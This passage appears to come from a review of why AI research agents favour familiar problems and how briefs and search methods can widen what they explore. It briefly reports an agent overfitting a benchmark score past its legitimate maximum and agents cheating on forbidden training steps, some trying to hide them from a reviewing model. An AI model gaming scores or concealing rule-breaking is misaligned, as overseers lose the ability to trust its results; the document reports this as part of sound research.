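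In a long run, the agent's own earlier work becomes part of the prompt. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that writes algorithms for finding the short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. The agent tended to get stuck refining one approach. Smith suspected that its record of past attempts was the cause, since a model whose context is full of one approach is more likely to continue with it. When progress stalled, a second agent took over without that history. Its prompt contained an assumption to question and an idea from an unrelated field, such as how architects plan for structural failure.

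Smith later compared the full scaffold, with its histories and worksheets, with a minimal prompt containing only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline and the last attempt. The minimal prompt scored 0.89 on average and the full scaffold about 0.80. This result fits the anchoring explanation, but the two prompts differed in many other ways, and the experiment measured scores, not variety.

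Anchoring on seed papers can't fully explain why models default to familiar problems. Agent Laboratory's ideas moved far from their seed papers and still ended up close together. If the seeds were the only influence, ideas from runs that started with different papers would have stayed apart.

### Rewards for finishing and scoring well

Familiar problems usually come with known methods, so an agent is more likely to finish them. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time on a familiar problem and 10% of the time on an unfamiliar one. If every finished project earns the same reward, the average reward is eight times higher for the familiar problem. This difference can favor familiar problems during training, when developers reinforce successful behavior, or during a run, when the scaffold keeps the best-scoring attempt.

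*Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (Pu, Lin and Chen, 2026) calls this the "reward trap". Its example is the search for superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. An agent rewarded for results keeps improving the cuprates, a well-known family of copper compounds, and never pursues the iron-based family because its first results look worse. Pu, Lin and Chen offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

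The PiEvo system also considers how informative an experiment would be. It picks the experiment with the lowest value of Δ²/I, where Δ is how far the expected result falls short of the best one and I is the expected information about which scientific principle holds. If a new cuprate has Δ = 0.1 and I = 0.01, its value is 1. An iron compound with Δ = 0.3 and I = 0.3 has a value of 0.3, so PiEvo would test the iron compound even though its expected result is worse.

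Smith's runs show how strongly a score can shape an agent's output. In one run, the agent's score on the benchmark it was optimizing rose above 1, the highest legitimate result on the underlying measure. Its algorithms' performance on separate data improved from 0.82 to 0.84 and then fell to 0.70. But the problem was fixed in advance, so these runs can't show whether a reward leads agents to choose more familiar problems, and I know of no experiment that does.

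Human scientists have a similar incentive to work on familiar problems. Stoeger's team warns that studying little-known genes could endanger junior scientists' careers. They also found that research funded by US government grants for exploratory or innovative work shows the same imbalance between well-studied and little-studied genes as the rest of the literature.

### Judges that prefer the familiar

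Many scaffolds have a language model pick the best ideas or papers. If that model rates familiar subjects higher, the final selection will be narrower than what the agents proposed.

*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), a working paper from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, examined this tendency with data from a tournament for economics papers. Agents write complete studies of public policies from public data, and the papers compete in pairs against each other and against articles from top journals. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* uses Claude Code to write the agents' papers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite decides each match, so it isn't judging its own work.

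Zampa measured how crowded the literature around each paper is. He embedded its abstract along with about 1.67 million economics abstracts and found the 100 most similar ones. The paper's literature support is the average of exp((s − 1)/τ) over those neighbors, where s is the cosine similarity and τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops. With τ at 0.1, a neighbor with a similarity of 0.9 counts for 0.37 and one at 0.7 counts for 0.05.

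Among the 928 AI-written papers, an increase of one standard deviation in literature support went with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Elo is the rating system used in chess, and a 45-point lead means winning about 56% of matches. Among the 41 human papers, the same increase went with 11 more points (interval −34 to 56). The human papers scored much higher overall, by 480 points on average.

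Zampa argues that the judge can't be the whole cause, because a judge that favored familiar topics should have favored them in the human papers too. He thinks it more likely that agents write better papers where the literature, and probably the training data, offers more to draw on. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The interval for human papers includes 45, so their true slope could be the same as the agents'. A direct test of the difference between the slopes was inconclusive for Elo but statistically significant for the tournament's other, more cautious rating. The human papers had also passed peer review at top journals, and the judge may have seen some of them in training.

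Crowded areas may also have better public data and more established methods, which would help an agent regardless of its training. The study measures how well agents do in crowded areas, not how often they choose them. But if a scaffold keeps only the most successful attempts, its output will shift toward those areas.

Zampa suggests repeating the comparison with human judges and a broader set of human papers. Switching to another company's model would be a weaker check, because *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* found that models from different companies shared the same preferences.

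### Are agents only sampling from their training?

Smith is more pessimistic, arguing that research agents mostly sample and recombine what the model learned in training. The evidence comes from ten versions of the DNA-pattern agent, most with part of the scaffold removed. Each version had ten runs of 15 evaluated attempts. Smith compared them with the best of 15 independent attempts by the same model, GLM-4.7, each made without feedback from earlier scores.

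Seven of the ten versions failed to beat fresh attempts with the no-scaffold prompt. The full scaffold did worse than fresh attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. On separate genomic data, the best algorithm from any version scored 0.877 and the best from a single fresh attempt scored 0.876. Smith concludes that none of the methods reliably exceeded what the model could produce in one try.

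One result points the other way, since the minimal prompt, which did let the agent build on its last attempt, clearly beat fresh attempts on the benchmark used during the search. That advantage disappeared on the separate data. The shared ceiling of about 0.88 could also be close to the best score the data allow, in which case every method would stop there, whether it reasons or samples. The experiment covers only one model and one well-studied problem.

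Sampling from training can still produce new results. An algorithm from the original project scored 0.842 on 132 datasets, ahead of the standard tool's 0.803. It combined known techniques with three strategies that Smith says no existing tool uses.

Pu and colleagues have a more optimistic explanation. They think agents stick to familiar ideas because they treat their starting assumptions as fixed and dismiss contrary results as errors. Their system, PiEvo, keeps a list of candidate principles, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities after every experiment. When results are too surprising under the leading principle, PiEvo has the model propose a new one and checks it against all the earlier evidence. On four benchmarks in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, PiEvo's solutions were about 30% better than those of the best earlier system.

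That suggests agents can use feedback well, but it doesn't refute Smith. The new principles still come from a language model, so feedback may only help select among ideas the model could already generate. The benchmarks also measure performance on simulated experiments and don't test whether a principle is new to science. A fairer comparison would give PiEvo and a series of fresh attempts the same budget on the same problem.

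The tests below help identify which cause dominates in a particular agent. Each test changes one suspected cause and keeps the rest of the setup the same.

| Cause | Tell-tale sign | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lopsided literature | Targets follow paper counts even when the prompt contains no papers | Replace the names of genes or materials with neutral codes and keep the data. The preference for famous targets should disappear |
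| Preference training | Fresh runs keep giving the same answer, though the model can list others on request | With an open model, compare versions from just before and just after preference training. Only the later one should be narrow |
| Anchoring on the prompt | Ideas reuse the methods and wording of the seed papers | Swap, shuffle or remove the seed papers and examples. The ideas should change with them |
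| Reward for finishing and scoring | The agent lists unusual ideas but pursues the ones with standard methods | Give it the same list and count a well-documented failure as success. Its choice should shift |
| Judge that prefers the familiar | The ideas are varied before selection and narrow after it | Have specialists rank the same ideas without seeing the judge's scores. Their selection should be more varied |

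## Choosing the problem and writing the instructions

Once a user knows why an agent keeps to familiar work, they can fix much of this in the agent's instructions. The biggest decision is which problem the agent should work on. A person can name the problem, an expert can list problems worth solving, or the agent can choose.

### A list drawn up by an expert

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. AI systems have solved some of them, but Bloom says that many of those were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. An agent that gets credit for each problem it solves would do best to start with those.

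*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a harder test, with 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. Solving any one of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal and was not supposed to immediately settle another.

Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. At Astra's rate, one solution costs about $10,000.

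With larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved five of the conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running record of the results, lists 17 conjectures that people or AI systems had solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

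The scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model, which took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise.

A curated list of problems stops the agent from drifting toward a familiar question, but the agent can still use a familiar method. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known technique may solve even a famous problem, so a new answer need not contain a new idea. Astra varied its arguments somewhat. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of one conjecture, and three among its four proofs of another.

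The list also reflects its curator's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. Few fields have such a catalogue, or questions precise enough for a computer to check the answers. Someone has to find the questions first, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider this the harder part of much mathematical research.

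### Leaving the choice to the agent

In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes AI systems that carry out a given task, such as predicting a protein's structure, from systems that suggest what to study. He is sceptical about letting machines set the agenda, but he describes the case for it. Nobody can read the whole literature, and specialisation hides useful connections between subjects. In one study he cites, 110 research group leaders rated 4,400 machine-generated ideas and gave nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Other systems look for connections that people are likely to miss because the relevant experts have never worked together.

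Khosrowi mainly objects that developers often test such systems on how well they predict what scientists went on to study, and then treat accurate predictions as good recommendations. Scientists choose topics partly for their merit, but also because of funding, fashion and whom they know. A system can therefore predict next year's papers well and still recommend the wrong work. Tang and Yang's frontier alignment has the same weakness. A connection that nobody else would study isn't necessarily a good recommendation either, because it may not be worth studying.

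Testing an agent's predictions gets harder once scientists follow its advice. If an agent recommends a topic and a thousand laboratories take it up, the prediction comes true even if the topic wasn't worth the work. In Khosrowi's model, an agent may speed up work that people would have done anyway, open up worthwhile work they would have missed, or keep them out of dead ends. It may also lead them into dead ends, or away from good questions that only people would have thought of. That last effect is especially hard to detect because the papers on those questions are never written.

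He also argues that choosing a question requires judging what matters, such as which disease deserves attention first. A machine that finds truths faster could set the agenda if the aim of science is truth of any kind, but people have to stay involved if the aim is truths that matter to them. Khosrowi objects to the compromise of having people fix the goals and the agent find the best route, because goals often change as the work proceeds, an agent's suggestions can carry hidden preferences, and scientists in a hurry to publish may not stop to examine them.

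These arguments are about what could happen, and Khosrowi says that evidence on the actual effects is missing. They seem strongest against an agent that picks a field's next topic from publication trends. They are weaker against one that proposes twenty hypotheses about a question somebody already considers important, since a person can read all twenty and reject them. For most runs, a person should choose the question and say what would make an answer valuable, let the agent propose the hypotheses, and reconsider the question after the first results.

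### When a familiar target is the right choice

A well-studied target makes sense for testing how good an agent is. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed small proteins that bind to a given target protein. Most of the targets came from standard benchmarks, so that Anthropic could compare the results with published ones.

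A model tested on a benchmark may remember an earlier design, so Anthropic added two newer targets, 15-PGDH and GDF-8, from recent design competitions. It also required the models to check that every design was original. After an initial prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, the models worked without scientific guidance and ran specialist design software themselves. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

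| Model | Set-up | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | All targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | All targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One target per 24-hour session | 35.1% |

Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one binder. Anthropic compares its rates with the 10 to 15% it calls typical, but that is the overall rate in Proteinbase, a public database with a different mix of targets and designers. The 35.1% and 26.7% rates aren't directly comparable with each other either, because only the single-target sessions included the two newer targets.

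Comparing results on the same target is fairer. Adaptyv, one of the two testing companies, compared Claude's designs with entries of the same type from its own past competitions. On the target TREM2, Claude's hit rate was 80% and the competitors' was 38.3%, but on a protein from the Nipah virus, Claude did not beat the best competitor's binder. The competitors may also have had far less computing power, since each of Claude's single-target sessions could use up to 2,500 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A human team with the same computing budget, tested in the same round, would have been a better baseline.

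The newer targets don't fully rule out remembered answers. According to Adaptyv, all 16 targets that Anthropic originally chose came from Adaptyv's competitions, hackathons and benchmark, so people had already worked on every one. The best evidence against copying is the strength of results such as Claude's best binder for 15-PGDH, which bound about 50 times as tightly as the best one from the competition. A copy of an earlier design could not have done that, although a modified version might have.

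Both companies benefit from a good result, since Anthropic sells the models and Adaptyv sells the tests. But Adaptyv's laboratory did not know which model had made each design, which protects the comparison between the two models. Anthropic plans more measurements to confirm the hit rates, and says binding is only the first step toward a drug.

We can learn little from this campaign about how an agent chooses questions, because people had already set the targets and the measure of success. In open-ended work, the instructions have to do more to steer the agent away from familiar answers.

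### Asking for novelty and excluding the familiar

The simplest instruction is to ask for something new. In Agent Laboratory, ideas generated under a strongly worded request for novelty were far from the seed papers but close to one another. One likely reason is that separate runs don't share their ideas, so each may produce the same "unusual" one. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes this limit in two older systems, SciMON and Nova, which push for novelty or variety only within a single run. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a method for making models' output more varied, criticizes existing methods for rarely letting users request diversity.

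An exclusion list is more specific because it names the targets or methods that the agent may not use as its main idea. Excluding one name mostly leads the agent to the next most familiar one. In the earlier example with three genes, if the brief excludes the famous gene and the relative odds of the other two stay the same, the less known gene comes up about 90% of the time and the obscure one about 10%.

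It is therefore better to exclude whole families of explanations, or to set a rule such as "no gene with more than 100 papers". Running the agent several times with the unchanged brief will show which families to exclude. A rule also keeps the famous names out of the brief, where they might draw the agent toward close relatives. Either kind of exclusion can rule out the correct answer, so the brief should still let the agent use excluded explanations for comparison.

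Someone also has to check that the agent followed its instructions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, forbade their agents to train on benchmark data or on a stronger model's output, and had a second model read the code before each method ran. They still found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent records, including attempts to hide a forbidden step. Those rules were meant to keep scoring fair, but an agent told to avoid certain methods could also present one of them under a different name.

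### Examples and starting directions

An example shows the agent what a good answer looks like, but also gives it something to copy. The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner comes close to testing this. Their Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for training methods that reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Some runs began with one idea from an experienced safety researcher. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully and then improve it, but they could drop it for a better one after a fair trial. Otherwise, these runs matched those in which the agents chose their own direction.

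Starting from a human idea did not improve the results. The agents' best methods, found after six hours of work on average, also beat the human ideas themselves, though the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. The experiment doesn't show whether examples anchor an agent, because every run began with the same kind of literature survey and the comparison covered scores rather than variety. But it suggests that one good example adds little when agents can read widely and test their own ideas.

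Giving each agent a different direction has more support. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, compared two teams of nine agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. In one team, each agent started with its own research direction. In the other, the agents started without one. Both teams looked for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Their score, called performance gap recovered, is

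PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak model's performance, c is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels, and s is its performance with the agents' method. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The team with assigned directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. One such team reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23.

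To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They computed the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents on nine different families give 3.17 bits, while six on one family and three on another give 0.92 bits. The team with assigned directions stayed varied, while agents without them soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

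The comparison used one team of each kind on one dataset, so chance may account for part of the difference. The problem also had a score, and assigned directions may help less in open-ended research. The agents could read each other's findings on a shared forum, which may have helped cause the undirected team to converge.

The April and August results are consistent if the benefit came from having different directions rather than expert ones. Each run in the August study started from a single idea, which can't send agents in different directions however good it is. This is only one possible explanation, since the two studies used different tasks and models.

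A person can write the starting directions in a few minutes, but the directions will reflect what that person already knows. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) presents a way to generate sensible directions that researchers would be unlikely to propose. Its survey of human opinion was small, with ten raters and 40 blind reviews, so such directions are best mixed with ordinary ones.

A direction should tell the agent where to start and leave the method open. In preliminary experiments, Wen and colleagues found that human-written workflows often constrained the agents needlessly and made them perform worse.

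### Asking for many candidates at once

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but when asked for a set, it gives a typical set, which includes rarer jokes. In creative writing, the method produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as the output from asking directly.

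The probabilities may not add much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used a set of simple questions to compare the method with a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, and the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Most of the gain over direct prompting may therefore come from asking for a list. Both models are old, and proposing hypotheses is not much like writing jokes or answering simple questions.

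To find rarer hypotheses, an agent can propose 20 and estimate how likely it would have been to give each one if asked for only one. It can then pick at random, with equal chances, from those below 5%, say. Picking in proportion to the estimates would favour the familiar hypotheses again. The estimates are rough, and a hypothesis can have a low probability because it is bad, so the agent still has to test what it picks.

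### Starting from data instead of papers

A brief can also have the agent start from raw data, which may include results that were never published, such as those on the little-known genes mentioned earlier.

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, a system that proposes hypotheses after looking at a few observations from a dataset. By default, it draws five observations at random each time. The researchers also tried picking the observations that the existing hypotheses explained worst. With this method, results improved quickly but levelled off after 10 to 15 rounds, while with random sampling they kept improving. By then, the unexplained cases mostly overlapped with patterns the system had already described.

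The study measured how well the hypotheses predicted outcomes, so it can't show whether they were new to science. Its results are still a good reason to have the agent look at random parts of the data throughout a run instead of concentrating on the first anomaly.

If the agent recognises the names in a dataset, it may still favour the famous ones. Replacing the names with codes prevents this, but it also keeps the agent from using helpful background knowledge. A compromise is to restore the names once the agent has written down its candidates.

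### A weak brief and a better one

Suppose a gardening society wants to know what attracts insects to garden plants. It has a table of 12,000 timed observations from 300 gardens. A first attempt at a brief might read:

> You are a brilliant ecologist. Read the five attached reviews on pollinators in gardens and propose a groundbreaking, novel hypothesis about which plants attract them. Be as creative as possible.

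A likely answer is that urban heat changes the microbes in lavender nectar and makes the flowers less attractive to bumblebees. This answer is invented, but it follows the pattern that Chen, Zhao and Cohan found most often in models' ideas, which is to connect two separate lines of work. Another run might replace lavender with borage and bumblebees with honeybees. A better brief would be:

> Explain why flies and beetles visit some garden plants much more often than others. A good explanation would predict visits to plants that are not in our data, and volunteers could test it in one summer. Start with the attached table, in which codes replace the plant names, and look at random samples of rows throughout the run. Do not open any papers until you have listed your candidates. You may use temperature, pesticides or nectar microbes for comparison, but not as the main explanation. First consider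 the plants that grow nearby. If the data give you no reason to continue with that idea, drop it and say why. List 20 candidate explanations, and for each, estimate the probability that you would have proposed it if we had asked for only one. Draw five at random from those below 5%. We will then send you the plant names. Replace any candidate that depends on a plant genus with more than 200 papers. Test the five on 150 of the gardens, then test any that succeed on the other 150. Report all five, since a well-documented failure counts as a finished run.

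The new question comes from the society, which has decided that flies and beetles deserve more attention than bees. It also includes a description of what a useful answer would do, so the agent doesn't have to guess. The praise and calls for creativity are gone because they give the agent no information about what is already familiar.

The reviews are also removed, because the agent might have just recombined them. The data and the coded names give the agent a different starting point. The excluded explanations are those that kept coming up when the society ran the weak brief 30 times. The limit of 200 papers rules out famous plants that nobody thought to list.

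Only the starting direction changes from run to run. Other agents begin with the time of day, the shape of the flower or its height above the ground. This change has the most direct experimental support. The list of 20 makes the agent go past its first few ideas, and the random draw keeps it from returning to the most typical idea.

The last paragraph of the brief removes a reason to choose safe hypotheses, because a failed test no longer counts against the agent. Splitting the gardens helps the agent avoid mistaking a pattern that appears in one half by chance for a real one.

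To test the new brief, the society can run it 30 times and compare the ideas with those from the weak brief, using the measurements described earlier. Changing the question will itself alter the results, so the society should also give the agent only the new question, in one plain sentence, and run that 30 times. If the full brief produces more varied ideas than the plain question, removing one instruction at a time will show which ones matter. The society should also check the share of hypotheses that pass on the second half of the gardens, because a brief can increase variety simply by producing worse ideas.

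## Organising the search so that agents do not converge

A good brief gives an agent varied starting points. Over a long run, though, the agent may test hundreds of ideas, and the scaffold's rules determine which earlier result each new idea builds on and which ideas get more time. Those rules can narrow the search to a few ideas even when the starting points were varied.

### Tree search over ideas

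Many scaffolds arrange the agent's attempts in a tree. The agent begins with several separate drafts, then repairs the ones that fail and improves the ones that work, and each change adds a branch. A greedy search always extends the best-scoring attempt. Monte Carlo tree search also goes back to branches it has rarely tried, in case an early low score was misleading.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) examined whether more varied drafts lead to better results. The study used 11,000 runs by six models on tasks from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entries. It measured variety as the Shannon entropy of the techniques, such as decision trees or image-recognition networks, that an agent planned to use in its first five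 drafts. Agents with more varied drafts won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

The six models fell into two groups, and the three that won more medals also had more varied drafts. This correlation doesn't show that variety helps, because a more capable model may be able to use more techniques and also write better code.

To separate the two, Audran-Reiss and colleagues kept the model the same (DeepSeek R1) and changed the prompt. Under the normal prompt, the agent sees its earlier drafts and has to propose something different each time, with one simple idea, two moderate ones and two advanced ones. Under the altered prompt, it has no set levels of complexity and has to propose ideas similar to its earlier drafts. Across 22 tasks with ten runs each, the altered prompt raised the share of tasks on which the agent used at most two techniques from 40% to 70%, and the agent won fewer medals.

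| Search | Medal rate, normal prompt | Medal rate, similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |

The prompt made a difference of seven to eight points, while the choice of search rule made a difference of 1.5 points at most.

About half of the drop came from two competitions on rewriting text the way people would say it aloud. The agents with similar ideas kept trying the same language model, T5, and kept running out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly because it gave agents alternatives when they failed to carry out an idea, and that benefit should shrink as models get better at coding. The experiment also doesn't show whether more variety than the normal prompt produces would help further.

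An agent that has to carry out its own ideas has an incentive to choose easy ones. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that systems built to carry out whole studies produced the most feasible ideas it measured, and that The AI Scientist, running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ones. One remedy is to have a second model propose the ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) let a coding agent ask such a model for help, and scores on MLE-bench rose when the developers trained the second model for this role. But on the research problems in *MLRC-Bench* (2025), extra ideas from people or AI did not consistently help. The agents tested there, which are now dated, struggled both to find good ideas and to implement them.

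### Searching for surprise

A tree search needs a signal for choosing which branch to extend, and an open-ended run has no score to serve as one. AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, instead uses Bayesian surprise, which is how much a result changes the language model's beliefs. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works on a dataset without a research question.

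For each hypothesis, the scaffold prompts GPT-4o 30 times to judge whether it is true and counts the answers. Agents then write and run code to test the hypothesis on the data. The scaffold adds the results to the prompt and runs it another 30 times.

In a simplified version, the share of "true" answers is the model's belief, p before the experiment and q after it. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

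surprise = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats.

| Belief before | Belief after | Calculation | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 ln 4.5 + 0.1 ln 0.125 = 1.354 − 0.208 | 1.15 nats |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 ln 1.125 + 0.1 ln 0.5 = 0.106 − 0.069 | 0.04 nats |

Both experiments leave the model equally convinced, but the one it expected to fail is about 30 times as surprising.

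AutoDiscovery's actual rule is stricter. It pools the model's answers from before and after the experiment and adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" as a neutral starting point. If the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before and 27 times out of 30 after, its belief moves from 7/32, or 0.22, to 34/62, or 0.55. The hypothesis counts as surprising only if the belief crosses 0.5, so a move from 0.8 to 0.9 does not count. Every crossing earns the same reward, whether the belief moves from 0.49 to 0.51 or reverses completely.

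Each node of AutoDiscovery's tree is a hypothesis with its test result. To decide where to work next, the scaffold starts at the top and moves to the child with the highest value of

s/n + C √(2 ln N / n)

where s is the number of surprising hypotheses in that child's branch, n is the number of visits to the branch, N is the number of visits to the parent, and C sets the weight on exploring. Suppose the parent has had 20 visits and C is 1. Branch A has had 16 visits and produced 8 surprises, and branch B has had 4 visits and produced 1.

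| Branch | Surprises per visit | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.47 |

The scaffold chooses B, although A has done better so far. A greedy search, which sets C to 0, would choose A. The scaffold keeps moving down until it reaches a node with room for another child. The more often a node has been visited, the more children it may have. The model then reads every hypothesis and result between that node and the top, and proposes the next experiment.

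Agarwal and colleagues tested AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprising hypotheses than the other search methods. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, a greedy search did just as well. They suspect that reasoning models repeat themselves less, so a more sophisticated search would have less repetition to correct.

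The main objection is that a hypothesis can surprise the model without being new to the field. A fact every specialist knows can surprise a model if the training data rarely mentions it, while a real discovery scores zero if the model happened to guess it. The paper's opening diagram uses the hypothesis that the femininity of a hurricane's name predicts the damage, with a 2020 journal reference beside it, so a surprising idea can already be in print.

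Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprise is only a proxy for novelty, but they have evidence that it is a better one than asking the model directly. Human raters were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising, compared with 11 to 21% when the search relied on the model's opinion of what was surprising, interesting or useful. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they were recruited online, had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Specialists in hurricanes or freshwater fish would probably be harder to surprise, so a surprising result still needs a precedent search.

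A search for surprising results also tends to turn up mistakes, because a coding error can contradict a sensible expectation just as a real discovery can. The developers judged that the agents had implemented about 98% of a sample of 175 experiments correctly, but faulty experiments could make up more than 2% of the surprising ones. Chance is a bigger worry, because if an agent tests 500 false hypotheses on one dataset at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 will appear to be true. Retesting those on data the agent hasn't seen can rule out most of them.

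*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents HypoAgents, a system that instead targets uncertainty by revising the hypotheses whose probability is closest to 0.5. After 12 rounds, the average Elo rating of its hypotheses had risen by 116 points, to slightly above that of real paper abstracts. A language model judged the comparisons behind these ratings. Because the system's evidence came from published papers rather than experiments, it probably favours hypotheses the literature already supports, so it seems better for refining an idea than for finding an unfamiliar one.

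### Tournaments and evolving populations

When no score or dataset can settle a question quickly, a scaffold can have ideas compete, with a language model as the judge. Google's AI co-scientist works on questions set by people and refines its hypotheses through evolution and debate between agents. In an evolutionary search, the model revises or combines the winning ideas to make the next generation and discards the rest.

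Repeated selection can amplify the effect of a judge's small bias toward familiar ideas. Suppose half of the ideas are familiar, and the judge picks the familiar idea in 60% of the matches between a familiar and an unfamiliar one. If ideas are paired at random and each winner is copied, a familiar share of p becomes p² + 1.2p(1 − p) in the next round. It rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to about 89% after ten. Real systems also change the winners, which may bring back some variety, but the judge still favours familiar ideas in every round.

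The judge may be the weakest part of the system even without such a bias. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that models generate better laws than they can reliably select, so they discard good candidates in the final choice.

A quality-diversity search can limit convergence by sorting ideas into families and keeping the best of each, so an unusual idea doesn't have to beat the most polished familiar one. *IDEAgent* (2026) applies this approach to research ideas. It argues that optimising quality alone produces similar ideas, while optimising diversity alone produces many that are trivial, unsound or unclear. A good division into families is essential, since a search that treats thirty famous genes as thirty families will keep an idea about each gene.

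*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2025) describes ASCollab, a system of 16 agents that resembles a small research community. The agents differ in expertise and habits, such as a preference for exploring or for working alone. In each of 40 rounds, every agent analyses data and writes a report, sometimes with a collaborator. Two other agents review each report without knowing who wrote it, and another agent ranks related reports in groups of four. The best half of the reports enter a shared archive that all the agents can search.

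Liu and colleagues asked the ASCollab agents only for novel and significant findings from data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a lymphoma. For comparison, they also ran agents with the same computing budget but no archive and no way to collaborate. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially with others, and the findings concentrated on a small set of genes. The top 25 findings from ASCollab contained no duplicates, and a specialist rated them higher on both novelty and quality.

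One finding linked kidney cancer to three genes involved in ferroptosis, an iron-dependent form of cell death. Another group later published part of this finding independently. The model's training data ended before that publication, and the developers found no sign that the agent had retrieved it. The match makes the finding more plausible, but it also means the agents were close to what researchers in the field were already pursuing.

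The evidence for ASCollab is thin. One person rated the findings, nobody tested them in a laboratory, and every agent used GPT-4o. Agents also gain reputation when their reports are cited, so in a longer run they could converge on fashionable topics.

In the April study by Wen and colleagues, agents without assigned directions also read one another's findings, yet they converged. They were all trying to raise the same score, and they probably converged because copying a successful method helped them do so. ASCollab's reviewers instead grade originality, so its agents benefit from avoiding what is already in the archive. Agents that share their results therefore need an incentive not to repeat them.

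### Fixing the prediction before the result

An agent trying to raise a score can also drift, making one small adjustment after another without ever testing the hypothesis that motivated the experiment. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) addresses this in a system that studies how simulated four-legged robots navigate. Each experiment has a card that records the prediction and the outcome in a fixed format, and the agent can't edit the card afterwards.

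In the gardening society's study, a card could contain the prediction that gardens with wild carrot get at least 20% more visits from flies. If the increase is 4%, the result goes on the card as a failure. Without the card, the agent might report that wild carrot helps "in some gardens", or switch to whichever insect happened to become more common.

The robot system also leaves all subjective decisions to one component, which stores the user's research preferences, while its subagents do only mechanical jobs. Over several batches of experiments, the system identified a bottleneck that people had overlooked, revived an approach the project had dropped, and disproved one of its own hypotheses.

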